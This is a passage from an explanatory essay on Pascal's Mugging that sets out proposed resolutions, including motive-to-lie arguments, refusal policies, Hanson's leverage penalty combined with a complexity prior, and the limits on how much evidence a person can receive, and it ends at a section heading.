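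They do not recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. An unnecessary drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the risk counts. The mugger might knock Pascal out at any one of a quadrillion instants. Each possibility is minute, but stepping back makes every one of them less likely, so Pascal should step back.

Hiller and Hasan are right that it makes no sense to count only the vast payoffs someone has mentioned. But once the unmentioned ones are included, the expected utilities of paying and refusing both fail to converge, which doesn't make them equal.

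Hiller and Hasan mention in a footnote that Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of solution. They come closest to answering him when the stranger says that some of the possibilities may objectively be more likely than others, but that Pascal has no reason to give either set a greater total value. This answer is better than it may seem, because expected utility depends on Pascal's own probabilities, and if he knows nothing that favors either set, the two could cancel exactly. Similarly, two beaches almost certainly have different numbers of grains of sand, but if you know nothing that distinguishes them, you should think each equally likely to have more, and the difference you expect is exactly zero.

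But Pascal is no longer perfectly ignorant once the mugger has spoken. If a passer-by tells you that the left-hand beach has more sand, you have a slight reason to believe it, even if he is unreliable. For the balance to stay exact, the mugger's promise would have to give Pascal no evidence about whether paying or refusing brings the reward. The stranger in the dialogue accepts that if the totals were not equivalent, "then maybe he should take your offer".

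### The motive to lie

Hiller and Hasan also argue that the attempted mugging should lower Pascal's credence that the mugger has superpowers. A being who could deliver the promised quadrillions of happy days would have little need for Pascal's wallet, whereas an ordinary thief would want it, so the attempt is much more probable if the man has no superpowers.

This seems right, but it doesn't lower the credence enough. Suppose the prior probability that he has the powers is 10^−40, and that a being with such powers is a million times less likely than an ordinary man to beg for money in an alley. The probability falls to about 10^−46, which is still enormous compared with one in a googolplex. The argument also doesn't restore the balance between opposite outcomes, because it applies equally to a powerful being who means to reward Pascal for his wallet and one who means to harm him.

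Bayes' rule limits how much difference lying can make. Let H be the hypothesis that the stranger can and will save a googolplex people if you pay, and let E be his making the offer. Then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E).

Liars can lower your credence in the stranger's story (H) only by making the offer (E) more common, which raises P(E). But P(E) can't exceed 1, so P(H given E) is never less than P(H) × P(E given H). Suppose the story has a prior of about 10^−301, as a 1,000-bit story does, and a real Matrix Lord has one chance in a billion of making you this offer. Your credence after hearing it is then at least about 10^−310, however many liars make the same offer. To bring that credence down to one in a googolplex, either the prior must be about that small or a real Matrix Lord must have almost no chance of making the offer. A thief's motive to lie gives you no reason to believe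 either.

Many people feel that a larger promise is less believable. In *Counting on numbers* (2009), Peter Baumann compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, as Bostrom's Pascal in effect does. According to the online post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), Baumann's solution is to make the probability depend on the size of the promise. The post objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so what matters is whether he has it.

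A reader defended Baumann with an example. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10^30 that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. If he promises only to do an easy card trick, you would probably give him about an 80 per cent chance of doing it, so your credence does depend on what he promises. But as the reply pointed out, the 80 per cent comes from the possibility that he does the trick without magic. Nobody can provide quadrillions of years of life without magic. Once a promise is too large to keep by ordinary means, there is no ordinary explanation left for a larger promise to rule out.

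The mugger can gain by naming larger numbers unless the promise's credibility falls at least in proportion to the number.

Clough, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, thought that it falls even faster. He would be worried if someone demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill one person, roughly a tenth as worried if the threat were to kill 1,000 people, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. This is a sensible way to judge human criminals, since very few of them could kill a million people. It is less clear that the pattern continues for someone who can create universes.

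Yudkowsky answered with the example of the first nuclear physicists, who had to calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, since the harm an event would do doesn't make it less likely. His example concerns a physical event, not a claim by someone who profits from being believed, so it leaves open whether larger claims are more often lies. But the limit on how much lying can offset the promise still applies to those claims.

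Hiller and Hasan's dialogue shows how hard it is to choose a rule for the fall. Their Pascal first says that the probability of receiving a promised x days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this probability by x always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no single promise is worth Pascal's wallet. Pascal also has to guess what the mugger will promise, and gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2^x. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^x other people to make the same promise silently. The 2^x promises cancel the 1/2^x, leaving terms that each approach a millionth of a day as x grows. There are infinitely many of these terms, so their sum is infinite. Pascal divides the sum by 1,000 quadrillion because the story about the Boss is so implausible, but it is still infinite.

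Pascal then replaces x in the denominator with 2^x, which makes the sum finite again. The mugger asks what justifies the new rule besides Pascal's wish to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits he has no independent reason. The mugger could also describe an even more powerful Boss.

The discussion under the 2010 post includes a case with no obvious motive to lie. "Pascal's Reformed Mugger" offers you, once only, any amount of utility you ask for, and wants nothing in return. If your credence that the mugger will deliver falls more slowly than the amount grows, some larger request always has higher expected value, so no request is best. If it falls in proportion, every request has the same expected value. You have a reason to stop at a particular amount only if your credence falls faster than that.

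Another participant proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires that, for any given state of knowledge, the probability of every event times its utility stays below some limit. Someone objected that the mugger could raise the limit by changing what you know, for example by naming a larger number. A single limit for all states of knowledge would prevent this. But the proposer saw that, if utility is unbounded, you could then never believe that some very large amounts were attainable, even if they were. Yudkowsky's essay on Pascal's Muggle raised essentially the same problem three years later.

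### A policy of refusing

A general policy of refusing might be wise even if paying would occasionally do great good. In the version where the mugger threatens to torture people, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends committing in advance to ignore all blackmail, so that nobody has a reason to threaten you. That policy doesn't cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade that would benefit both sides, but a policy against paying for unsupported promises would.

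In *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends such a policy. He would refuse the man in the alley at first, although he gives the man's story a probability far above five in a googolplex, but he would pay if the man then tore open the sky. Before the sky opens, the man can gain from lying, and so can anyone else who learns that Mowshowitz pays for such stories. Afterwards, neither can, because opening the sky must cost more than five dollars, a being who could do it would have easier ways to get money, and ordinary swindlers couldn't copy him.

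Mowshowitz bases this on functional decision theory, under which you choose as if you were deciding what your decision procedure, and any like it, will do everywhere it is used. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people handed over money to anyone who pointed one at them. Similarly, if people pay more when they hear a larger number, those asking for money will quote larger numbers. Mowshowitz would care much more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if he could check the figures, but he doesn't want to reward someone for making up a bigger number.

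This is sound practical advice, but one reader replied that it doesn't solve the original problem. Without a tiny prior, the harm from being known to pay muggers is far too small to matter. If a new mugger took five dollars from you every day for sixty years, you would lose $109,500. Even if the policy killed all eight billion people on Earth, the loss would be trivial beside a googolplex lives multiplied by 10^−310. Another reader doubted that muggers would come at all, since hardly anyone would both learn of your policy and think five dollars worth the trouble of reaching you. If they did come, you could pay the first few and then stop.

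Mowshowitz answered that his reasons also applied in other worlds. People there who reason as he does will make the same choice, including the people the mugger claims he can save and perhaps the Matrix Lords themselves. If the Lords' ancestors had spent their industrial age cheating one another with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the Matrix. A policy of paying could therefore lose as many lives as the mugger promises to save.

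This puts enormous stakes on both sides, but it brings back the difficulty with cancellation. A difference of 10^−50 between the two probabilities would determine which side outweighs the other, and nobody knows which probability is larger.

Nor does it help simply to add more people who make the same choice. Suppose M people in different worlds receive the offer and all follow one policy. A fraction q of the offers are genuine, each genuine offer saves N lives worth v each, and every payment costs c. Paying is the better policy if

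M × q × N × v > M × c.

M cancels from both sides, leaving q × N × v > c. This is the test each person faced alone, except that q replaces the probability that the payment makes the difference.

The policy argument therefore needs a reason to think that q shrinks as N grows, and Mowshowitz suggests one. The people in all these worlds can't each get the chance to save a googolplex others, so it seems reasonable to cap their total impact at about one life per person. If everyone receives such an offer, q × N is then at most about 1, and everyday drawbacks such as attracting more muggers matter again. Mowshowitz saw that this reasoning was close to a leverage penalty, which his essay had called "a crude hack". A leverage penalty is a prior that shrinks in proportion to the number of people one could affect.

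## Where does a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 come from?

If people decide the fate of about one life each, on average, at most about one person in N can decide the fate of N lives. A promise of 3↑↑↑3 lives then has a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 of being true, far lower than the complexity penalty alone could make it.

*Pascal's Muggle* derives the tiny probability in two ways. One is to infer what someone who refuses to pay must believe. The other, which Yudkowsky credits to the economist Robin Hanson, is to reason from how few people can have so much influence.

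### What a refusal implies

Suppose you value lives linearly, always choose the act with the highest expected utility, and refuse to pay the mugger five dollars. If five dollars is worth a millionth of a life, your probability that paying saves N lives can be at most 1/(1,000,000 × N). When N is 3↑↑↑3, the factor of a million is negligible, so your probability must be about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less, even if you never thought of that number.

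When the mugger in Yudkowsky's dialogue asks whether he really thinks the probability is that low, Yudkowsky answers that it probably has to follow, and calls it a "revealed belief". Economists similarly infer people's preferences from what they buy.

Refusing a bet implies a low probability of winning only if the person chooses by expected value and values the payoff in proportion to its size. Someone who turns down a one-dollar ticket for a million-dollar prize may think the chance of winning is below one in a million. But they may also care less about the second half-million than the first, or not choose by expected value at all. The mugger's victim could refuse for the same reasons. But a victim who accepts both assumptions and puts the probability at one in a trillion can't consistently refuse.

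This route also gives no reason to think the probability is correct, because a person who adopts it to keep five dollars has chosen a belief for its convenience. Yudkowsky's better reason is that expected utilities have to converge, which they don't under a complexity penalty alone. With linear utility, the sum can converge only if p(N) × N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so p(N) must be below 1/N for all but finitely many values of N. Even someone willing to pay the mugger can't compare any two acts by expected utility unless the sums converge.

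The sum would still converge with a finite number of exceptions, and 3↑↑↑3 could be one of them. And the fact that a calculation needs small probabilities doesn't make the events improbable.

### Hanson's argument

Two days after Yudkowsky posted *Pascal's Mugging* in October 2007, Hanson offered an independent reason in a comment. Other readers had proposed a low prior for any state of the world in which very many people suffer. Hanson thought it more promising to assume "a low correlation" between such states and whatever a random person says he can bring about. Brian Tomasik quotes the comment in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) and calls it the most popular resolution in the original discussion.

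Yudkowsky at first mistook Hanson's claim for another arbitrary penalty on large numbers of victims. Then another reader, Michael Vassar, remarked that the claim was easy to prove, and Yudkowsky looked for the proof. He realised that if 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence. The probability that one person's choice controls the whole crowd must therefore fall in proportion to the size of the crowd.

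Hanson's argument makes it improbable that you, in particular, decide what happens to a googolplex people. It doesn't give a low prior to large worlds, which would be hard to justify when a short program can generate an enormous population. A world of that size can still be probable if its program is short. One participant in the discussion said that we can easily imagine a world where everyone runs into the same absurdly powerful person, but not one where everyone has that much power over other people. The mugger's powers give you a reason to pay only if his action depends on yours.

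The proof is a counting argument. In a town of a million people where each resident's fate depends on exactly one person's decision, at most 1,000 people can each decide the fate of 1,000 residents, because together they would decide all million fates. A randomly chosen resident therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. In a town twice as large, there could be twice as many such people, but the maximum chance would be the same. Similarly, if the average income is $50,000, no more than one person in ten can earn $500,000.

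In real life, several people usually share responsibility for what happens to someone, and a person's fate can turn on more than one occasion. Yudkowsky allows for ten of each. The counting then goes as follows:

1. "Solely responsible" means that the chain of causes runs through no more than 10 people's decisions. At most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event.
2. A person's "fate" means something important enough that it can be settled on at most 10 occasions.
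3. Each person's fate therefore has at most 10 × 10 = 100 links to people responsible for it. In a world of M people, there are at most 100 × M links.
4. Anyone responsible for the fates of N people accounts for at least N of these links. At most 100 × M / N people can be in that position.
5. Dividing by M gives the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them, which is at most 100/N.

Because the size of the world cancels out, the limit is the same in every finite world, so it also holds if you don't know which one you are in. The exact allowance hardly matters. Replacing each 10 with 1,000 would raise the limit to a million divided by N, which is still unimaginably small when N is 3↑↑↑3.

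Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty because it applies to hypotheses that give one person an unusual amount of influence. He thinks we would all accept it when assigning priors "at the dawn of reasoning", before looking at any evidence, and that our later conclusions about universes and their complexity should be consistent with it.

He also gives a version that doesn't require defining a person or a decision. It uses a causal graph, a diagram in which nodes stand for events and arrows run from causes to effects. A node with sole control over N others is like the root of a tree with N leaves, and a node picked at random is far more likely to be a leaf. The chance that a random node has sole control over 3↑↑↑3 others is at most about 100/3↑↑↑3.

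The counting argument requires the graph to be finite. In a tree that branches forever, every node can have sole control over N others, even though each has only one node controlling it. If the tree stops at any level, the counting works again, because all but about one in N of the nodes are leaves, which control nothing. Yudkowsky responds that if the problems arise only with infinity, then infinity may be the source of the problem.

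### Are you a random person?

The counting result applies to a randomly chosen person. To apply it to yourself, you have to assume that, before you consider any evidence, you are equally likely to be anyone in your world. This is an anthropic assumption, one about how to reason from your own place among all observers. A critic can accept the arithmetic and still reject this assumption.

Solomonoff induction does not include this penalty, as one reader of the 2007 post pointed out. Suppose the mugger adds that he will make every simulated person aware that they are simulated and powerless. You have no such awareness, so if his story is true, you must be the one person at the root. The reader estimated that the whole story would take far fewer than 10^50 bits to describe. Its Solomonoff prior would then be greater than one in 2^(10^50), which is far too large to offset 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

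On Hanson's reasoning, the mugger gains nothing by adding this detail. If his story is true, only about one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 has experiences like yours, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for you to be that person. A Solomonoff hypothesis doesn't lose probability for this coincidence, because it only has to specify which person you are, and "the person who meets the mugger" is a short description however many people there are.

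The leverage penalty therefore doesn't follow from the complexity penalty, so anyone who wants it has to add it. Another reader warned that anyone who changes their prior in this way would also have to accept the physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, you are unlikely to be among the first tiny fraction of all the humans who will ever live, so humanity probably doesn't have a vast future. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept.

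### Why leverage is not enough

If the probability of saving N lives is 1/N, the expected number of lives saved is

(1/N) × N = 1.

If the prior probability falls in proportion to the promised payoff, the expected payoff is the same for a thousand lives, a googolplex or 3↑↑↑3, so the mugger can't improve his offer by naming a bigger number. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* tries to justify such a prior to limit what an agent can lose.

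But at a probability of exactly 1/N you should still pay, because saving one life on average for five dollars is a very good bargain. Refusing makes sense only if the probability is below 1/(1,000,000 × N), and the counting argument allows a probability as high as 100/N, which is 100 million times greater. That gap is trivial next to 3↑↑↑3, but it determines whether you should pay.

Yudkowsky shows how absurd this becomes by having the victim haggle. The mugger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 people for $5, and the victim gives this a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. The mugger points out that this is one life for $5, on average. The victim replies that charities working to prevent human extinction offer better value, but that he also likes to do some good on a smaller scale. He asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny, and the mugger agrees. The victim calculates that the probability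 of this is 500/3↑↑↑3, which makes it one life for a penny on average, and he pays.

A penny is one five-hundredth of $5, so the victim has asked for one five-hundredth as many lives. Dividing the number of lives by 500 makes the promise 500 times as probable, so he still expects to save one life, now for a penny. He could have asked for far fewer lives and the expected number saved would still be one. With these probabilities, it would be worth giving a penny to almost any stranger who promises to save lives.

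The second difficulty appears when you add up all the possibilities. Paying might save exactly one life, exactly two, exactly three and so on. If saving exactly n lives has a probability of 1/n, the expected number of lives saved is

1 × 1 + (1/2) × 2 + (1/3) × 3 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is infinite. Starting the list at 3↑↑↑3 doesn't help, because there are still infinitely many larger numbers and each of them adds 1.

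These figures can't all be probabilities. The possibilities exclude one another, so their probabilities should sum to no more than 1, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is already about 1.08. The counting argument gives only an upper limit on your chance of being the person in control, because that chance also depends on how probable each possible world is to begin with.

### Adding the complexity penalty

The complexity penalty supplies those probabilities. With K(n) again standing for the length of the shortest program that outputs n, the hypothesis that paying saves n lives gets the prior

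2^−K(n) × 1/n.

The first factor, 2^−K(n), is the complexity penalty, and the second, 1/n, is the leverage penalty. Multiplying by n to get the expected number of lives cancels the leverage penalty and leaves 2^−K(n).

A toy example with only four possible payoffs shows the effect. Suppose their programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111.

| Lives at stake | Program | Complexity penalty | Leverage penalty | Expected lives saved |
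|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a googol | 10 | 1/4 | 1/googol | 1/4 |
| a googolplex | 110 | 1/8 | 1/googolplex | 1/8 |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/3↑↑↑3 | 1/8 |

The last column adds up to one life. Without the leverage penalty, the bottom row alone would contribute 3↑↑↑3/8 lives.

The same cancellation works for every whole number at once:

Σ 2^−K(n) × (1/n) × n = Σ 2^−K(n) ≤ 1.

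The sum can't exceed 1 because 2^−K(n) is the chance that a run of coin tosses begins with the shortest program for n. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can begin with the shortest program for only one number. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their chances sum to at most 1.

The argument also covers complete stories about muggers, which take many more bits to describe than the number alone. If you replace K(n) with the length of the program for each story, the sum is still at most 1. Stories that involve enormous harms have negative terms, but the absolute values of all the terms still add up to at most 1, so the total converges to the same number whatever order you add them in. Using Hanson's full allowance of 100/n raises the bound from 1 to 100.

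De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule out this prior. The theorem requires a computable lower limit on probabilities, and dividing by the impact removes that limit because the impacts that programs can produce grow faster than any computable function.

The combined prior also justifies refusing. If five dollars is worth a millionth of a life and the leverage penalty is exactly 1/N, refusing is right whenever the mugger's story takes more than 20 bits to describe. For the penny offer, the threshold is 29 bits. A story of 1,000 bits makes his offer worth about 10^−301 of a life, whatever number he names. Promising *at least* a googolplex lives doesn't help him, because in any finite world the average person is responsible for the fates of at most 100 people, and the very large possibilities can't push the average above that.

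Any weights that sum to no more than 1 over all possible worlds would converge just as well as weights based on complexity. The reason to use complexity is the older one, that it favours simple explanations and predicts well.

### A finite amount of reality

Penalties on probability affect what you believe as well as what you do, so Yudkowsky asks what the world would have to be like for these probabilities to be right. The two penalties come from unrelated lines of thought and might contradict each other. Logicians show that a theory is consistent by finding a model, a structure in which all of the theory's statements are true. Yudkowsky looks for a model in which both penalties are correct.

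Yudkowsky's candidate is based on the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists as a real universe. In *Pascal's Muggle*, each universe has a fixed amount of what he calls "magical reality fluid", equal to 2 to the power of minus the complexity of its program. The universe's causal nodes share this fluid equally, so if there are 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of it. The multiverse then contains a finite amount of reality, however many people live in it.

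Suppose the mugger's universe has a 1,000-bit program and contains a googolplex people, and count only people as nodes. The universe's share of reality is about 10^−301. Your share, as the person in the alley, is 10^−301 divided by a googolplex. Almost all of the universe's share belongs to people in the mugger's simulations. If your probability of being someone matches their share of reality, you should think it vastly more likely that you are one of them than the person he asks for five dollars.

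Yudkowsky finds some support for this in quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, which he favours, a measurement with two equally likely results leaves two branches of the world, each with half the original weight. After ten such measurements there are 1,024 branches, each with 1/1,024 of the original weight, so the total weight is unchanged. He suggests that every other part of the multiverse may also divide a fixed amount of reality instead of creating more.

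The programmer Wei Dai made a related proposal in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007, before Hanson's comment. He also started from the weights of quantum branches, but used them to discount the value of people's lives instead of the probability of being in control. Under his proposal, the more information it takes to describe a person's universe and then locate them in it, the less that person counts. The combined weight of everyone in a universe can't exceed the prior probability of that universe, so a vast population can't dominate the calculation.

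Yudkowsky was sceptical and asked whether the value of his life was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. He also asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at himself, so that a very simple program could find him. Dai answered that the expansion reduces everyone's value by the same factor, and that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost as much as his own. Dai also had doubts about the proposal, but he insisted that people's value must be discounted in some way, because otherwise the expected utilities don't converge.

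Yudkowsky's 2013 picture avoids the problem of the arrow by giving every node in a universe an equal share of reality. It also needs equal shares to keep the probability of being the person who controls everyone else at about 1/N. If nodes that were easier to describe got more reality, that person might get a large share, since "the person who controls everyone else" is a short description.

The leverage penalty also depends on the total weight being fixed. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which gives a world more probability the more observers it contains. Applied without limit, this assumption would multiply the probability of the mugger's world by about N and cancel the penalty. Bostrom asked in 2007 whether Dai's proposal relied on the assumption. Dai said that it did, but that the effect was limited, because even infinitely many observers can't have more combined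 weight than their universe has.

If the picture holds together, the two penalties are consistent, but they still may not be true. Yudkowsky admits that part of his motive for this version is that it lets the sum over all real things converge. He had earlier doubted a penalty on long computations because it would solve the problem but might not be true. That doubt applies just as much to an equal division of reality, for which the only physical evidence he offers is an analogy with quantum mechanics.

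Infinite universes are a further problem, because infinitely many nodes can't have equal shares of a finite total. Equal shares would add up to infinity unless each was zero, in which case the total would be zero. Yudkowsky suggests that either only programs with finitely many nodes exist, or some rule divides the reality unequally, into shares such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He also allows that our beliefs may need a finite total even if the world itself has no such limit.

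Yudkowsky says he is confused about all this. He chose the obviously wrong name "magical reality fluid" so that he would not mistake his reasoning about his confusion for a solution.

### A prior for an AI

Yudkowsky wanted more than a reason to refuse the mugger, because he expected that people would eventually have to build a prior into a self-improving AI. An AI whose expected utilities didn't converge would have no sound basis for choosing anything. His best idea for a prior that would work even when some possible worlds are explosively large was to combine a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. He saw no good alternative to some kind of leverage penalty, and he thought Hanson's rationale for it was by far the best he had heard.

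He was no more confident than that, describing the proposal as "both recent and weak even by my standards" and worrying that it might have crazy implications for other anthropic problems. He thought someone might find holes in it, or a better solution, within an hour after he posted the essay. He first called designing such a prior a "semi-open" problem, and later changed this to "wide-open".

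## What happens when the mugger produces evidence?

So far the stranger has offered only his word, and a prior of one in a googolplex is enough to dismiss him. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the Muggle is someone who keeps to this prior even when the stranger produces evidence.

### The sky opens

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the stranger makes his usual offer. You put the probability at about one in a googolplex and keep your money. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes containing tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street scream, so they can evidently see it too. The gap shows the stranger at a keyboard. He explains that his home universe has plenty of computing power, and that he wants a video of this for a decision theory conference because his people have long argued about how to sum expected utilities. Then he asks for the five dollars again.

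In "Pascal's Muggle", you refuse to pay because the mugger still hasn't given you enough evidence. He offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it. He also offers to teach you the physics of the universe above and let you explore the program containing the googolplex people, where you could meet about three billion of them in a century at one per second. You tell him that none of this would help. You are not "a total Muggle", so you can believe that he is a Matrix Lord, but you can't believe that he will save a googolplex people if you pay. He points to a green button in the sky and says he only has to press it to save them. You are certain that he is lying, and he leaves without the money.

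The stranger had suspected that your tiny probability was just an excuse. Most people who say "one in a googolplex" mean that they don't believe him and don't want to pay, and they would reconsider if the sky opened, but you meant the number literally. He remarks that you are behaving like an AI that someone actually programmed with a leverage penalty.

One reader, posing as another Matrix Lord, pointed out that the burning sky proves the stranger is powerful, but not that he keeps his word or that your five dollars affects what he does. No third party holds the money and controls the button, nobody stronger can force him to keep his promise, and he has no future dealings with you that would give him a reason to keep it. These are good reasons for doubt, but like the motive to lie, they don't come close to justifying a probability of one in a googolplex.

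### How much evidence can a person receive?

At about 3.3 bits of evidence for each factor of ten, getting from one in a googolplex to even odds takes about

3.3 × 10^100 bits.

In the dialogue, you estimate that your eyes send about a hundred megabits a second, of which about one megabit gets through the brain's first stage of processing. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so at one megabit a second you would take in about 3.2 × 10^15 bits in a long life.

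A bit of data is not the same thing as a bit of evidence. Another reader pointed out that nothing in probability theory stops a single bit of data from carrying any amount of evidence. Suppose you had given a lamp one chance in a googolplex of lighting up, and it then lit up. A hypothesis that had predicted this would become about a googolplex times more probable relative to its rivals. The difficulty is that nobody can reasonably be so sure of what they are about to see. If H is the stranger's claim and E is what you see, the likelihood ratio is

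P(E given H) / P(E given not H).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. The numerator can't exceed 1. The denominator includes every way you could see E when H is false, including your own nerves producing it by mistake. If the probability of such a mistake is h, the denominator is at least h, so the ratio can't exceed 1/h.

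Yudkowsky supposes that each bit of sensory data has at least one chance in a trillion of being wrong. A single bit can then multiply the odds by no more than about 10^12, and a century of data by no more than about

(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(4 × 10^16).

This is well below his own limit of 10^(10^26) "at the absurdly most". A century of such evidence amounts to about 1.3 × 10^17 bits, so you would need more than 10^83 such centuries to believe a claim with a prior probability of one in a googolplex. One century would raise the exponent in your probability from minus a googol to minus a googol plus 40 quadrillion.

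The real limit is much lower, because this calculation assumes that errors occur independently, one bit at a time. A fever or a drug can produce millions of false bits together. If there is one chance in 10^30 that you are hallucinating the whole scene, then the scene can't give you more than about 100 bits of evidence, however long it lasts. Yudkowsky also mentions Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form by a chance arrangement of matter and have false memories. He expects that being one of these, or some other exotic mind, would become the most likely explanation well before the evidence reached his limit.

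One reader proposed ignoring the possibility that you are hallucinating. If you are dreaming, you won't really be five dollars poorer, so you might as well act as if the sky has opened. Others replied that people can recover from delusions, that some actions make recovery more likely, and that the rule would leave you unable to deal with optical illusions. The rule also wouldn't make the promise believable. Even if the sky really has opened, the stranger could be a Matrix Lord who is lying, and your prior favours that explanation by practically a googolplex to one.

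A probability of one in a googolplex isn't zero, so in principle evidence can raise it. But as you tell the stranger, it works much like zero for a human being.

### The physicist's equations

A few days later, you are in your office at a physics institute when a colleague brings you an explanation of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Her equations are simple, and they exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. You are excited until you work out the consequences. If the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations, and could create about a googolplex people that way. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so people on Earth today could affect a googolplex lives. The prior probability of being in a position to affect that many lives is about one in a googolplex, so you tell her that the equations must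 be wrong.

A petabyte is only 8 × 10^15 bits, so data on this scale can't overcome the prior.

Your colleague tries to keep her equations by suggesting that the effects of everything she does might happen to cancel out, to about the googolth decimal place, leaving her no influence on whether those people exist. You reply that only about a hundred billion people will have lived by the time the future is settled, so her share of the influence can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion. One ten-trillionth of a googolplex is 10^(10^100 − 13), which is still practically a googolplex.

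This case is harder to dismiss than the one in the alley, because nobody is asking for money or has a motive to lie, and the evidence is the same kind that supports the rest of physics. The prior you adopted to deal with a swindler also limits which laws of nature you can believe.

One reader objected that physicists judge a theory by whether it fits the data and makes good predictions, not by its effect on future generations. If such effects counted, the reader argued, we would have to reject relativity, because its speed limit will keep countless people from reaching the stars, and Archimedes' law of buoyancy, because ships have affected billions of lives. The reply was that a speed limit reduces our influence, so a leverage penalty doesn't count against relativity. The penalty for buoyancy would be a factor of ten billion, or only about 33 bits, which is trivial compared with the evidence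 from seeing something float in a bath.

This defends the penalty well for existing physics. But the objection is right about the dark-energy equations, and Yudkowsky tells the story because rejecting them is absurd.

Hanson's reasoning offers the physicist another option, because it penalises your position in the world and not the world's size. You could accept the equations but doubt that you are an early human. With a googolplex descendants, far more people will hallucinate a morning at a physics institute than ever spent one there. But if the institute is probably a hallucination, so are the telescopes, and you lose the evidence for the equations. You could instead accept the equations and insist that our descendants will never use them to create so many people, whatever we do now, but you would have to keep insisting on this however much progress their engineers made.

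### Stakes the size of the visible universe

At smaller scales, the leverage penalty is easy to overcome. Yudkowsky considers the universe as it appears to be, with no aliens and about 10^80 atoms in the galaxies we can reach. He supposes that our descendants might turn these atoms into about 10^80 centuries of life. The estimate is very loose, and he reuses the number of atoms because the exact size doesn't matter to the argument.

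About 10^11 people have ever lived on Earth, for no more than a century or so each. Hanson's limit of 100/N allowed for 10 people sharing responsibility on each of 10 occasions. Here all 10^11 people share it, so the limit becomes

(10^11 × 10) / 10^80 = 10^−68.

This is roughly the prior probability of being one of the people who decide what happens to everyone else. It is tiny, but 226 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it.

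Evidence of that strength is easy to get. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The odds that a person has that name are at best one to a million, yet the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driver's licence. Hearing the name therefore gave the listener evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 million to 1, or 24 bits. Ten independent pieces of evidence like that would be more than enough. Your eyes send you 226 bits of data in less than a quarter of a millisecond, and the room you are sitting in probably looks unlike anything people see outside those first 10^11 centuries of life.

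Random hallucinations are not a serious problem at this scale. A hallucination would match a particular room in a thousand independent yes-or-no details only about once in 10^301 attempts, and there are only 10^80 centuries of life in which those attempts could occur. By contrast, if our descendants deliberately simulated your experiences 10^20 times for every time someone really had them, you would probably be in a simulation, and your expected influence on the future would be correspondingly smaller. But Yudkowsky points out that the leverage penalty gives you no reason to believe in such simulations when the stakes are only 10^80.

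Suppose you also think you are one of perhaps 10^4 people in history who make a major contribution to a project that saves humanity's future. Being one of those 10^4 people out of 10^11 takes only another 23 bits of evidence. About nine-tenths of the improbability, measured in bits, comes from being an early human. Anyone who thinks it is impossible to get the last 23 bits should find it much harder to believe that they are an early human living on Earth.

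Yudkowsky warns that people can become Muggles even without a tiny prior. Someone might give themselves a one-in-a-million chance of doing something important, then dismiss all evidence of success because deluded people also think they have evidence. No argument or achievement could change that person's mind. By the same standard, they should conclude that they are deluded about being an Earthling.

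He expresses the leverage penalty as a condition for coherent belief: your experiences have to be at least as rare as your leverage is great. If you think you decide what happens to N other people, then, apart from the small allowances in Hanson's argument, no more than about one person in N can have experiences like yours. Early humans can meet this condition for 10^80 centuries of life. The person in the alley can't meet it for a googolplex lives. If the stranger is telling the truth, at least a googolplex people exist. Suppose one in 10^30 of them hallucinates a scene like this one. Then

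10^(10^100 − 30)

people are hallucinating it, and only one is really there.

This makes the Muggle look less stubborn than he does in the dialogue. If the stranger's story is true, almost everyone who sees evidence for it is mistaken. Another reader compares this to a lottery on a planet with 3↑↑↑3 people. Catherine wins, and a lottery official comes to her door and asks for her identity card. As a prank, one person in 7.6 trillion has dressed up as an official to steal people's cards. On such a planet, there are an enormous number of these pranksters and only one real official. Catherine should keep her card even if the prize is 7.6 trillion times as valuable as the card.

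However, this defence misleads people when the claim is true. The real winner refuses the real official, and the one person in the alley who could save a googolplex lives is as sure as all the others that he can't, though he might still decide to pay.

### Must every low prior have this defect?

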